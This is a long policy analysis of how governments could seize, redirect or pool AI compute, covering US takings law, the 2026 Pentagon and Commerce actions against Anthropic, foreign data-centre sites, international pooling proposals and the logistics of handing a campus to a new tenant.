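Current proposals in Congress target models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at frontier AI rules. It recommends that any power to restrict a model be temporary and subject to public disclosure and court review. A law that reassigned chips would need similar safeguards even more, because it could determine which labs survive.

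### Would the government have to pay a lab?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This covers movable property as well as land, so the owner of seized chips would have a claim. A lab that only rents the chips would have a harder time making one, and two Supreme Court decisions support opposite conclusions.

In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Army had taken over a Chicago warehouse for a year, with an option to stay longer. General Motors had about six years left on its lease and had to move its car parts out. The government wanted to pay what the empty building would rent for on a long lease. The Court held that the government owed the rent a temporary occupier would pay a long-term tenant who had to move out, which could be much more. The government also had to pay for the equipment General Motors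 had installed and lost.

In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from Allegheny Steel at less than the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all of Allegheny's plate production for 1918 and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia received no compensation for the lost contract. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government had appropriated the steel, which Omnia didn't yet own, but had only frustrated the contract by making it impossible to perform.

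The lab in the hypothetical dedicated-campus deal resembles General Motors because it has a right to particular machines for a fixed period and already uses them. A general cloud customer resembles Omnia because it has only the supplier's promise to provide some computing from a fleet the supplier controls.

A third case falls between the two and may be the best guide for servers that a supplier reserves for one customer. International Paper ran a mill with water it had a right to draw from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls. In the First World War the government requisitioned the power company's output, and the power company cut off the mill's water for most of 1918. The government argued that it had made a deal only with the power company. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1931, because the government had intended to use that water and had taken International Paper's right to it.

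International Paper's right counted as property under New York law. OpenAI's right to "exclusive use" of CoreWeave's servers comes from a service contract, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court that this right is also property.

| What the lab holds | Closest case | Likely result if the government takes the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five-year lease of TPUs from AI XPV Platform | General Motors | Payment for the lost use of the chips |
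| OpenAI's exclusive servers at CoreWeave | International Paper or Omnia | Uncertain |
| General cloud capacity | Omnia | No payment from the government |
| Anthropic's chips from SpaceXAI, once either side can leave | Depends on the contract | Little, since the right is secure for only 90 days |

To see what a successful claim might be worth, suppose the government takes the 100,000 accelerators on the dedicated campus for a year. The lab leases each one for $2 an hour, and a short-term customer would pay $3.

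Compensation: 100,000 × 8,760 × $3 ≈ $2.63 billion

Rent still due: 100,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $1.75 billion

The lab would keep about $880 million after paying its landlord. But courts don't normally compensate for lost business. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. At that ratio, $1.75 billion of chips would support about $3 billion of sales, so the lab could lose more than it received. That doesn't include later sales lost because customers never came back.

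The lease could also remove the claim to compensation. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the Court held that a tenant had no right to compensation if its lease had a clause ending it automatically when the government took the building. Landlords often include such clauses so that they and their lenders get the whole payment. Anthropic's chip lease is partly blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it has this clause.

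The government can influence which case applies by choosing how it acts. If it occupied the dedicated campus, it would probably owe the lab money. If it instead sent the campus's owner a rated order, and the owner broke its promise to the lab to comply, the government could argue that *Omnia* applied, and section 707 would protect the owner. The lab might then have no claim against anyone. Labs that expect the government to intervene have a reason to prefer leases of specific chips to general cloud contracts.

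### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the government instead pressured a lab by threatening its business relationships. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* recounts. In February the Pentagon threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. The first threat implied that Anthropic's model was essential to national defence, which was hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger.

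The Pentagon chose the second. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, he said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so if his statement had been legally binding as worded, they would have had to stop renting chips to Anthropic or give up their military contracts.

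The laws behind the designation are much narrower. They let the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of certain government purchases, even as a subcontractor, but they don't regulate a contractor's other business. Anthropic said the formal letter, which arrived in early March, applied only to the use of its models in work for the Pentagon. Microsoft, Google and Amazon continued to offer those models to other customers, and no major supplier is known to have cut off Anthropic's compute because of the designation.

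The suppliers also had a financial reason to resist. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. Even if Amazon received all of it, the money would be about 8% of the $110 billion Anthropic has since promised to spend with Amazon. The threat could work better against a small neocloud that hoped to sell mainly to the government.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes with different routes for judicial review. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the designation under one statute, along with Trump's instruction to agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined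 to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts, but other agencies could work with the company.

These early rulings decided what should happen during the litigation and don't settle how far a designation can reach. The Center for American Progress described the administration as still fighting in court in August. But Judge Lin's decision shows that a lab can sometimes stop this kind of pressure within weeks, which may be sooner than it could get compensation for seized chips.

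### The June export-control order

The government acted much faster in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned off both models for everyone.

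Two weeks later Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both models were available again by 1 July.

Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the Anthropic order, according to the legal forum Just Security. That law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that a particular activity needs a licence, if the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the Anthropic order unprecedented because it targeted the mere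 use of a model.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. US rules can treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who asks a model a question sees the answer, not the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether Commerce could have treated each answer as what was released, but objects that the letter named the models and no particular outputs, and that Commerce has previously said that potential access isn't a release.

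Members of Congress also asked, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Commerce's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic got its models back before any court ruled on the dispute.

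The order didn't transfer any chips. Anthropic kept its contracts and could presumably use the idle capacity for research or for its other models, but it lost some of the income that pays for compute. If an order like this lasted long enough for Anthropic to miss its rent, Broadcom and Google could take over the leases they support. Control of the hardware would then pass to them, not to the government.

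The order also affects suppliers more directly. Mayer Brown warns that it creates uncertainty for cloud companies because it extends export controls to providing access to a model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide access to Anthropic's models, so a future order could require them to get licences too.

The June episode seems to have made other labs more cooperative. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release the model widely. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The framework was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell which models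 it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with other governments.

A formal licensing requirement would need a basis in an existing or new law, and courts would quickly block one that had none, according to another Just Security analysis. That protects a lab willing to sue. But a lab waiting for permission to release its most valuable model might prefer to do what officials ask, even if they asked it to lend compute to a national project and had no legal power to require it.

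## What changes if the pool spans several countries?

US government orders are much harder to enforce abroad, where other governments control the land, the power supply and the police. So far, outsiders can identify only a little foreign capacity that the labs have signed for. Foreign companies own or finance much more capacity than that inside the United States.

### How much of the compute is foreign?

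Anthropic's clearest commitment abroad is at Tydal in Norway, on the site of a Bitcoin mine. It will reportedly pay $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts, expected in two phases by March 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*. The mining company Bitdeer runs the site, and Anthropic rents from Volta, a start-up that Forkast describes as Singapore-based. Ticong's *Anthropic's Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* (2026) notes that in August the campus was unfinished and the financing still conditional.

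Anthropic's deal with the London company Nscale is much larger, but those chips will be in West Virginia. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* puts the deal at about 460 megawatts over six years. Tydal would make up about 1% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in total commitments, and Nscale about 5%.

OpenAI's main foreign site is Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi. Khazna, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42, is developing it within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Stargate UAE's share is 1 gigawatt, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site, according to an official statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*.

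War may change that plan. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later its armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country is planning a network of smaller, protected sites to replace the single campus, though it isn't clear whether the government has approved it. Scattered sites would suit inference better than a very large training run.

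OpenAI planned to be an early customer of a 230-megawatt campus in Narvik, in northern Norway. It never concluded a deal with Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft is renting 30,000 more Nvidia chips there instead, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. OpenAI will use the capacity through Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

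| Site | Foreign company involved | How the lab gets the chips | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 (UAE), developer | OpenAI operates the site with Oracle | 1 gigawatt |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale (Britain), owner | OpenAI rents through Microsoft | 230 megawatts |
| Tydal, Norway | Bitdeer (Singapore), operator | Anthropic rents through Volta | 133 megawatts |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Nscale (Britain), developer | Anthropic rents from Nscale | 460 megawatts |
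| Ohio campus | SoftBank (Japan), through SB Energy | OpenAI leases the site | 8–10 gigawatts |

The three sites abroad add up to less than 1.4 gigawatts, even if the labs get all of it. The Ohio campus alone could be six times as large. The true foreign share is probably higher than these sites suggest, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft can also serve the labs from data centres in many countries, but the companies haven't published a breakdown.

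European providers build heavily in America. Nscale's deals with Microsoft cover about 104,000 chips in Texas, 52,000 in Norway and 12,600 in Portugal, according to European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO*. Even counting the additional 30,000 chips at Narvik, more than half are in Texas. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, serves a large Microsoft contract from New Jersey.

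Foreign money also reaches American sites through their owners, such as SoftBank in Ohio. Singapore's GIC and Australia's Macquarie are investors in Anthropic's partner platform. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) reports that OpenAI is discussing another arrangement with SB Energy, in which OpenAI would lease a data centre for about 300 megawatts of its custom Jalapeno chips. Gulf funds may invest in OpenAI itself. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) mentions talks about a $20–30 billion financing round.

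American law applies to a data centre in the United States even if its owner is foreign. But foreign ownership matters if a pool with foreign members wants to buy one, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can review a foreign takeover of an American business, and the president can block or undo it. An ordinary contract to rent computing power would usually not be subject to this review.

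### Which government can order what?

The country hosting the machines has the most direct power over them, because it can send inspectors, ration electricity or seize the building. Control over electricity could give the UAE strong leverage. At full size, the planned campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE's national security adviser also chairs G42, the campus's developer, so the company is unlikely to resist its own government.

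A state can give orders to companies incorporated there. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, an American provider must hand over data it controls in response to a valid US order, even if the data are stored in Norway. The act gives the US government no right to use the chips there. American priority orders generally don't bind a foreign company's plants abroad, but the Pentagon has arrangements with allies, including Norway and Britain, through which it can ask their companies to put its orders first.

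US export controls also continue to cover advanced American chips after they leave the country. This gives Washington more leverage in the UAE than in Norway. The most advanced chips have needed a licence for the UAE since 2023, while a Norwegian buyer generally hasn't needed one unless its parent company is in a country such as China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

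A licence can limit who uses the chips, and changing the user can require permission even within the same country. If G42 wanted to hand licensed chips to a joint body, it would probably need US permission again. If it went ahead without permission, the United States could refuse future chips, spare parts and support, and could prosecute anyone within its reach. It couldn't switch off the machines unless an American company ran them or had kept a technical means of doing so.

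### Conflicting orders in Narvik

The Narvik campus is in Norway and has a British owner, an American cloud company and an American lab as the final user. Suppose that in early 2028 the Pentagon sends Microsoft a rated order for the use of 30,000 chips for 100 days, and Microsoft plans to fill it from Narvik. The same week, Norway runs short of hydropower, rations electricity and orders the campus to halve its consumption.

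Norway's order governs the site, so Nscale has to obey it, and perhaps 15,000 chips keep running. Microsoft still owes the Pentagon the rest. It can obey both governments, but it has to find the equivalent of 15,000 chips elsewhere, probably by displacing customers in the United States.

Suppose the United States orders Microsoft to cut off the pool's European members, while Norway orders that the campus keep serving them. Microsoft can't comply with both. It would probably obey the United States, where it has its headquarters and much of its business. Norway could then tell Nscale to disconnect Microsoft and give the European members direct access. Britain could support Nscale under the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which lets ministers forbid companies in Britain to comply with certain foreign orders.

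Nscale might still give in to pressure from the US government. It needs American chips for every new site, and its $45 billion contract with Anthropic in West Virginia is worth about seven times Microsoft's original commitment at Narvik.

A dispute in 1982 went much the same way. President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. The company obeyed, so France controlled where the finished compressors went, but the United States then cut the company off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions that November, after protests from several allies.

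### Could Norway take the campus?

Norway's constitution requires full compensation when the state takes property for public use, and this covers movable property as well as land. The main expropriation law, from 1959, covers only land, buildings and things fixed to them. Servers can be removed from their racks, so Norway might be able to take the Narvik building under this law but not the chips inside. It would then need another legal basis for the chips, such as the armed forces' power to requisition supplies in wartime.

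A court would set the price of the building, normally at the higher of its sale value and its value in use. Nscale would have the clearest claim to payment. Microsoft could argue that it had lost a valuable right to use the site, but OpenAI, which rents from Microsoft, would have a weaker case.

Norway can also stop some sales. In 2021 it used its security law to block a Russian-controlled company from buying Bergen Engines, which maintained engines for the Norwegian navy. A pool trying to buy the Narvik campus might face a similar review if Norway distrusted a member government.

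### European merger and cloud law

A merger of two labs needs the European Commission's approval if their combined worldwide revenue exceeds €5 billion and each earns more than €250 million in the EU, with an exception for companies that do most of their EU business in one country. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly pass those thresholds, so they would need approval before completing a merger even if they had no data centres in Europe.

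A pool can avoid merger control if nobody gains lasting control of a business. A contract for a block of servers wouldn't normally count as a merger, and neither would a joint research body that served only its members, though the Commission would still judge such a body under the rules on agreements between competitors. The Commission also defines mergers broadly. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft had in effect acquired part of the start-up Inflection by hiring most of its staff and licensing its technology. It dropped the case because the deal was too small to fall within its jurisdiction, but that limit wouldn't help the largest labs.

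The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers in the EU a right to change provider. The provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. This would help a European member bring its data and software to a pool, but the chips would stay with the old provider. Providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and a lab that signs its contract from San Francisco probably doesn't count as a customer in the EU.

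### Three designs for an international pool

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has argued for a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits both companies and countries. The more concrete proposals differ greatly in what they would require of the companies that own chips.

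The European version of the CERN idea would require them only to sell chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes buying about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips and putting them on at most five campuses. It estimates the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, including €13 billion for the chips, and describes renting from foreign clouds as risky. Each superchip contains two GPUs, so the laboratory would have about 400,000 GPUs, roughly as much compute as OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

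*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution set up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that combines public and private money. Member countries would keep ultimate control, and the body could earn income by renting out spare compute. Because it would buy new chips, no lab would have to transfer a contract, and the labs' existing compute would stay outside the pool.

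Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, is a more commercial model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that members invested in the system, paid to use it and earned a return. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. At first, the members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what each had paid, under the agreement in the treaty archive of Britain's FCDO (1966). A later treaty, which the Government of Malta has published, provided for Intelsat itself to own satellites.

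Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AI. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve another 10% for countries that followed the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. It would hire one or more labs to build its models, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

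The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, barely enough. (Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote, so the real threshold might be easier to reach.)

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding country's leaders would have access to a kill switch. Norway and the UAE aren't founders, so Narvik, Tydal and Stargate UAE wouldn't count towards the foreign half. The project would have to build or buy that capacity elsewhere. Members could contribute goods and services instead of money, but a government that offered a cloud company's chips would first have to buy, rent or requisition them.

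The third proposal would cover chips that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor its use. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which a cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach at half its peak 8-bit speed.

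Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a declared site and use them remotely. An international technical body would have to approve every transfer of chips, and owners couldn't destroy even broken ones without supervision. The body would also have to approve medium-sized training runs. It would therefore have some of the powers of a pool, but its purpose would be to limit training rather than carry it out.

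| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title to the chips | The joint body, presumably | The project or its members | Existing owners |
| Operator | The joint body | Labs under contract, with project oversight | Existing operators, with inspectors |
| How owners are paid | Purchase price | Purchase price, rent or shares | Customers' rent, and compensation if the state takes property |
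| Effect on existing supply contracts | None | Frontier training moves into the project | Large training runs stop |

The treaty would be the hardest of the three on suppliers and labs. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take property and compensate the owners under the Fifth Amendment. But a company that kept its chips and lost only the right to train large models on them would have to prove that the restriction was a taking to be compensated. Courts seldom accept this if the property keeps much of its value, and the chips could still earn money by running existing models. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments unless its contracts or a new law released it.

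### The chip supply chain as a lever

Countries with few AI chips can still have a strong bargaining position if they make something essential to producing them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most leading AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to these chips.

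The governments of countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment could offer to supply only countries that joined a pool. In Forethought's proposal, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are founders partly because they could threaten to withhold chips or equipment, or to sell to China instead. Taiwan has the most leverage, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. The United States also has leverage over the companies that make chips and equipment, because its export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology.

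A cut-off could affect some companies sooner than others. Without new memory or processors, accelerator production would stop once manufacturers had used up their stocks. A ban on new lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect, because chip factories can use their existing machines for many years. ASML could shorten that time by refusing to service them.

None of this would take away chips that already work. But if the world's compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of it by the end of that year. Control over the supply of new chips is therefore powerful while the industry is growing quickly. It becomes less powerful if growth slows, or if a country already has enough chips for what it wants to do. Forethought expects that America's dependence on TSMC and ASML could fade once America owned enough chips to develop AGI.

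The draft treaty would control both new and existing chips. Inspectors would track each accelerator from the factories that make its processor and memory to the site where it is installed, and production would halt at any factory they couldn't monitor. The treaty would normally forbid sales to countries outside it. Its council could also cap annual chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

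### Chips in China

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and almost no American contract or order can direct what they run in China. The labs have no leases there to transfer, and an American rated order has no force. The US government can refuse to license a chip sale, but once the chip is in a Chinese data centre, the government can do little except threaten to block later deliveries. That threat is weaker now that Huawei is China's main source of AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia was preparing in April 2026 to export its H200 to China, which would add American chips that no American pool could use.

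Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is easier for the United States to cut off. An American cloud company has to obey an American order to stop serving them, and a foreign company may comply to protect its supply of chips. China could retaliate, because rules it adopted in 2021 allow it to forbid compliance with some foreign restrictions.

Beijing can pool Chinese compute without any of this. Its 2010 national defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, after it declares a mobilisation. Beijing could probably also get a good deal of informal cooperation from Chinese companies.

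An international pool can therefore include China's chips only if the Chinese government agrees. Forethought would invite China to buy shares as an ordinary member, which would give it little say over decisions. Scher and colleagues would give China and the United States each a seat and a veto on the treaty's council. In return, China would have to declare its data centres and let inspectors in, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have to open theirs on the same terms.

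## What would cloud providers and chip vendors have to do in practice?

Once a supplier has agreed to serve a pool, or a government has ordered it to, the supplier still has to give the new tenant access to the chips. This probably takes weeks if the site is already running and the tenant has software that runs on them. Making several sites work together on one training run is much harder.

### Handing over a campus

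Suppose a joint body replaces the lab as the user of the hypothetical dedicated campus, which has 100,000 accelerators in one building. The owner keeps the chips and the owner's staff keep running the building, so no hardware has to move. The lab first has to deal with the work already running on the chips.

A lab can stop a training run at short notice by saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume, and continue when it has chips elsewhere. Customers' requests can't wait, so the lab has to start copies of its models at other sites, gradually move requests there and check for errors before it switches off the old copies. If it has promised some customers to process their data in a particular country, it needs replacement chips there.

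A lab can usually take those chips from its own research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Suppose a lab has a million similar chips, uses 300,000 of them to serve customers, and gives up a campus of 100,000 chips that all serve customers. If it moves 100,000 research chips to replace them, its customers might not notice, and its research fleet shrinks from 700,000 to 600,000, or by 14%.

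The provider then assigns the capacity to the joint body's accounts and cancels the old lab's access. On a general cloud service, this is mostly a change of quotas. On bare-metal servers, the lab's engineers may have administrator rights over every machine, and its automated programs hold passwords and keys. The provider has to find and cancel all of this access, and reset the small management computers that can restart or reinstall a server while its main system is off.

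The servers' drives may still contain model weights and customers' conversations. If the lab encrypted the drives, destroying the keys makes the data unreadable almost at once. Overwriting a 20-terabyte hard disk at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours, although the provider can overwrite all the disks at the same time. The provider should also reinstall the firmware, the low-level software inside chips and network cards, because someone with administrator rights could have tampered with it.

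Next, engineers disconnect the servers from the old lab's private network and connect them to the joint body's. If several rival labs will use the campus, each needs its own partition, so a program on one lab's servers can't reach another's. Shared storage and the management computers need the same separation, and they are easier to overlook.

The new tenant will want to run its own security checks before it sends valuable weights to the site. It may ask who holds keys to the building, how the provider vets its technicians, and whether the firmware matches the manufacturer's signed version. Each member of a pool has its own security policy, and the strictest policy would probably apply to everyone. At a site that has never held a frontier model's weights, meeting that standard could take longer than all the other steps.

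Few people have to change jobs. The technicians who replace failed parts work for the operator and can stay, but the joint body needs engineers on call who know the site. Billing starts when the chips pass agreed tests of their speed and network connections. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so both sides should agree in advance who pays for the chips during a dispute over a failed test.

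### How long do the data take to move?

A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes:

1,000,000 ÷ 12.5 = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

A terabit link is ten times as fast and would carry 100 petabytes in a little over nine days. Links seldom run at full speed for that long, and at 70% of capacity the two transfers would take 32 hours and 13 days.

Most of what a lab needs to start work is much smaller. The sizes below are illustrative.

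| Data | Size | 100-gigabit link | Terabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Full training checkpoint of that model | 14 terabytes | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 50 trillion tokens of prepared text | 200 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| A large web archive before filtering | 10 petabytes | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 44 million hours of video | 100 petabytes | 93 days | 9 days |

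(Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads, at about 4 bytes each. The checkpoint is larger than the weights because a common training method stores about 14 bytes for every parameter. The video runs at 5 megabits a second.)

Only video, unfiltered web data and large archives reach many petabytes. The archives might hold users' uploaded files, recorded conversations or old checkpoints. A lab that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 100 days and kept them all would have 34 petabytes of checkpoints.

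The joint body could start work before all the data has arrived. It could copy a model's weights in the morning and serve its first customers that day. It could send training data as the run needs it. Spreading 200 terabytes over a 100-day run takes 23 megabytes a second, about 0.2% of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link.

A lab could find it harder to leave a site than to move in, because it may have a lot of stored data to move out. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, the capacity it rents to Anthropic includes "exabyte-scale storage". Moving an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) over a terabit-per-second link would take 93 days, slightly longer than the contract's notice period. Anthropic probably keeps far less than an exabyte of unique data there, and the transfer time is a good reason to keep it that way.

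Transfer fees are a minor concern. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving 100 petabytes would cost $5 million, about as much as leaving the campus idle for a day.

### How quickly did Anthropic move into Colossus?

The fastest known handover between rival labs took place in Memphis. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic signed their agreements on 3 May 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, "within the month". Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits the same day, but it credited several compute deals, so the increase doesn't prove that the new chips were already working.

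On 20 May, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown wrote that the company would also add GB200 chips at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. The two sites were to provide about 325,000 GPUs. SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while capacity increased. If SpaceX kept to that schedule, the whole handover took about eight weeks from signing.

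Neither company has published the date when Claude first ran there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic had started by 1 June, based only on the promise in the announcement. Satellite images from 15 June show no major changes since February except some solar panels next to the site. A third electrical substation was in place by then, so Anthropic moved into a finished building.

This was an easy case for several reasons. Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). SpaceX owned the chips and ran the site. Anthropic already used Nvidia GPUs elsewhere, and SpaceX supplied the storage, ordinary processors and networking that the GPUs need.

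Anthropic also planned to use Colossus 1 to serve its subscribers. SpaceXAI's announcement, reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*, lists H100s, H200s and newer GB200s at the site. This mixture suits inference better than training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In inference, a small group of chips can answer each request without waiting for the others.

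The companies have said little about what they had to change. Anthropic presumably had to install and tune its software for each type of GPU. SpaceXAI had to find other chips for any models it was still running at Colossus 1. It withdrew one Grok model with less than two weeks' notice. Willison wondered whether that model had been running at Colossus 1, but nobody has confirmed this.

Anthropic and its rival SpaceX share a campus at Colossus 2. Robonomics estimates that about 95,000 of Anthropic's GPUs are there, and according to SpaceX's May filing, quoted by Willison, Grok 5 is training at the same site. The companies haven't explained how they keep their networks apart. Still, both have accepted that competing labs can train or run their models at a site with one owner, which a pool would also require.

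Google's deal with SpaceX had a slower timetable. The companies signed on 5 June, and SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver the GPUs, probably because it still had to install many of them. SpaceX says it once brought a cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days. A pool could therefore expect to get existing chips within weeks, but new ones would take at least three months, even if the builder were unusually fast and had already ordered the hardware.

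A handover at one of Amazon's or Google's sites would probably be slower than at Colossus 1 if the new tenant had never used Trainium chips or TPUs, or if the chips were handling customers' requests until the last day.

### What ties a chip to its maker?

Researchers write programs in general-purpose languages, and a compiler translates them into instructions for a particular chip. Google's compiler for TPUs is XLA, and Amazon's equivalent for Trainium is Neuron. Much of XLA is open source, but Google distributes the part that drives the TPUs only in compiled form, which outsiders can't easily modify. If a new model runs slowly or gives wrong results, the fault may lie in the compiler, and the tenant may need the vendor's engineers to find it.

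The same vendors also design how the chips connect. Google links up to 9,216 of its TPUv7s into one system, using optical switches that can route around failed equipment. A tenant with the chips but not the software for those switches would have a much less useful machine. This is true even at sites Google doesn't operate, such as Lake Mariner.

Amazon runs nearly all Trainium chips in its own data centres, so one company supplies the chip, the software, the network and the repairs. To use Anthropic's Trainium capacity, a pool would need Amazon's daily cooperation and the engineers who write Anthropic's software for these chips. If Anthropic transferred its contract but kept its staff, the pool might take months to use the capacity well.

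Nvidia's chips are easier to take over because more engineers know how to program them. CUDA, the software underneath most programs for Nvidia GPUs, is free to download, and a new tenant can accept the licence on its own. Nvidia also sells a software package, AI Enterprise, which it has listed at $4,500 per GPU a year, or $450 million a year for 100,000 GPUs. A lab that writes its own tools can do without most of the package.

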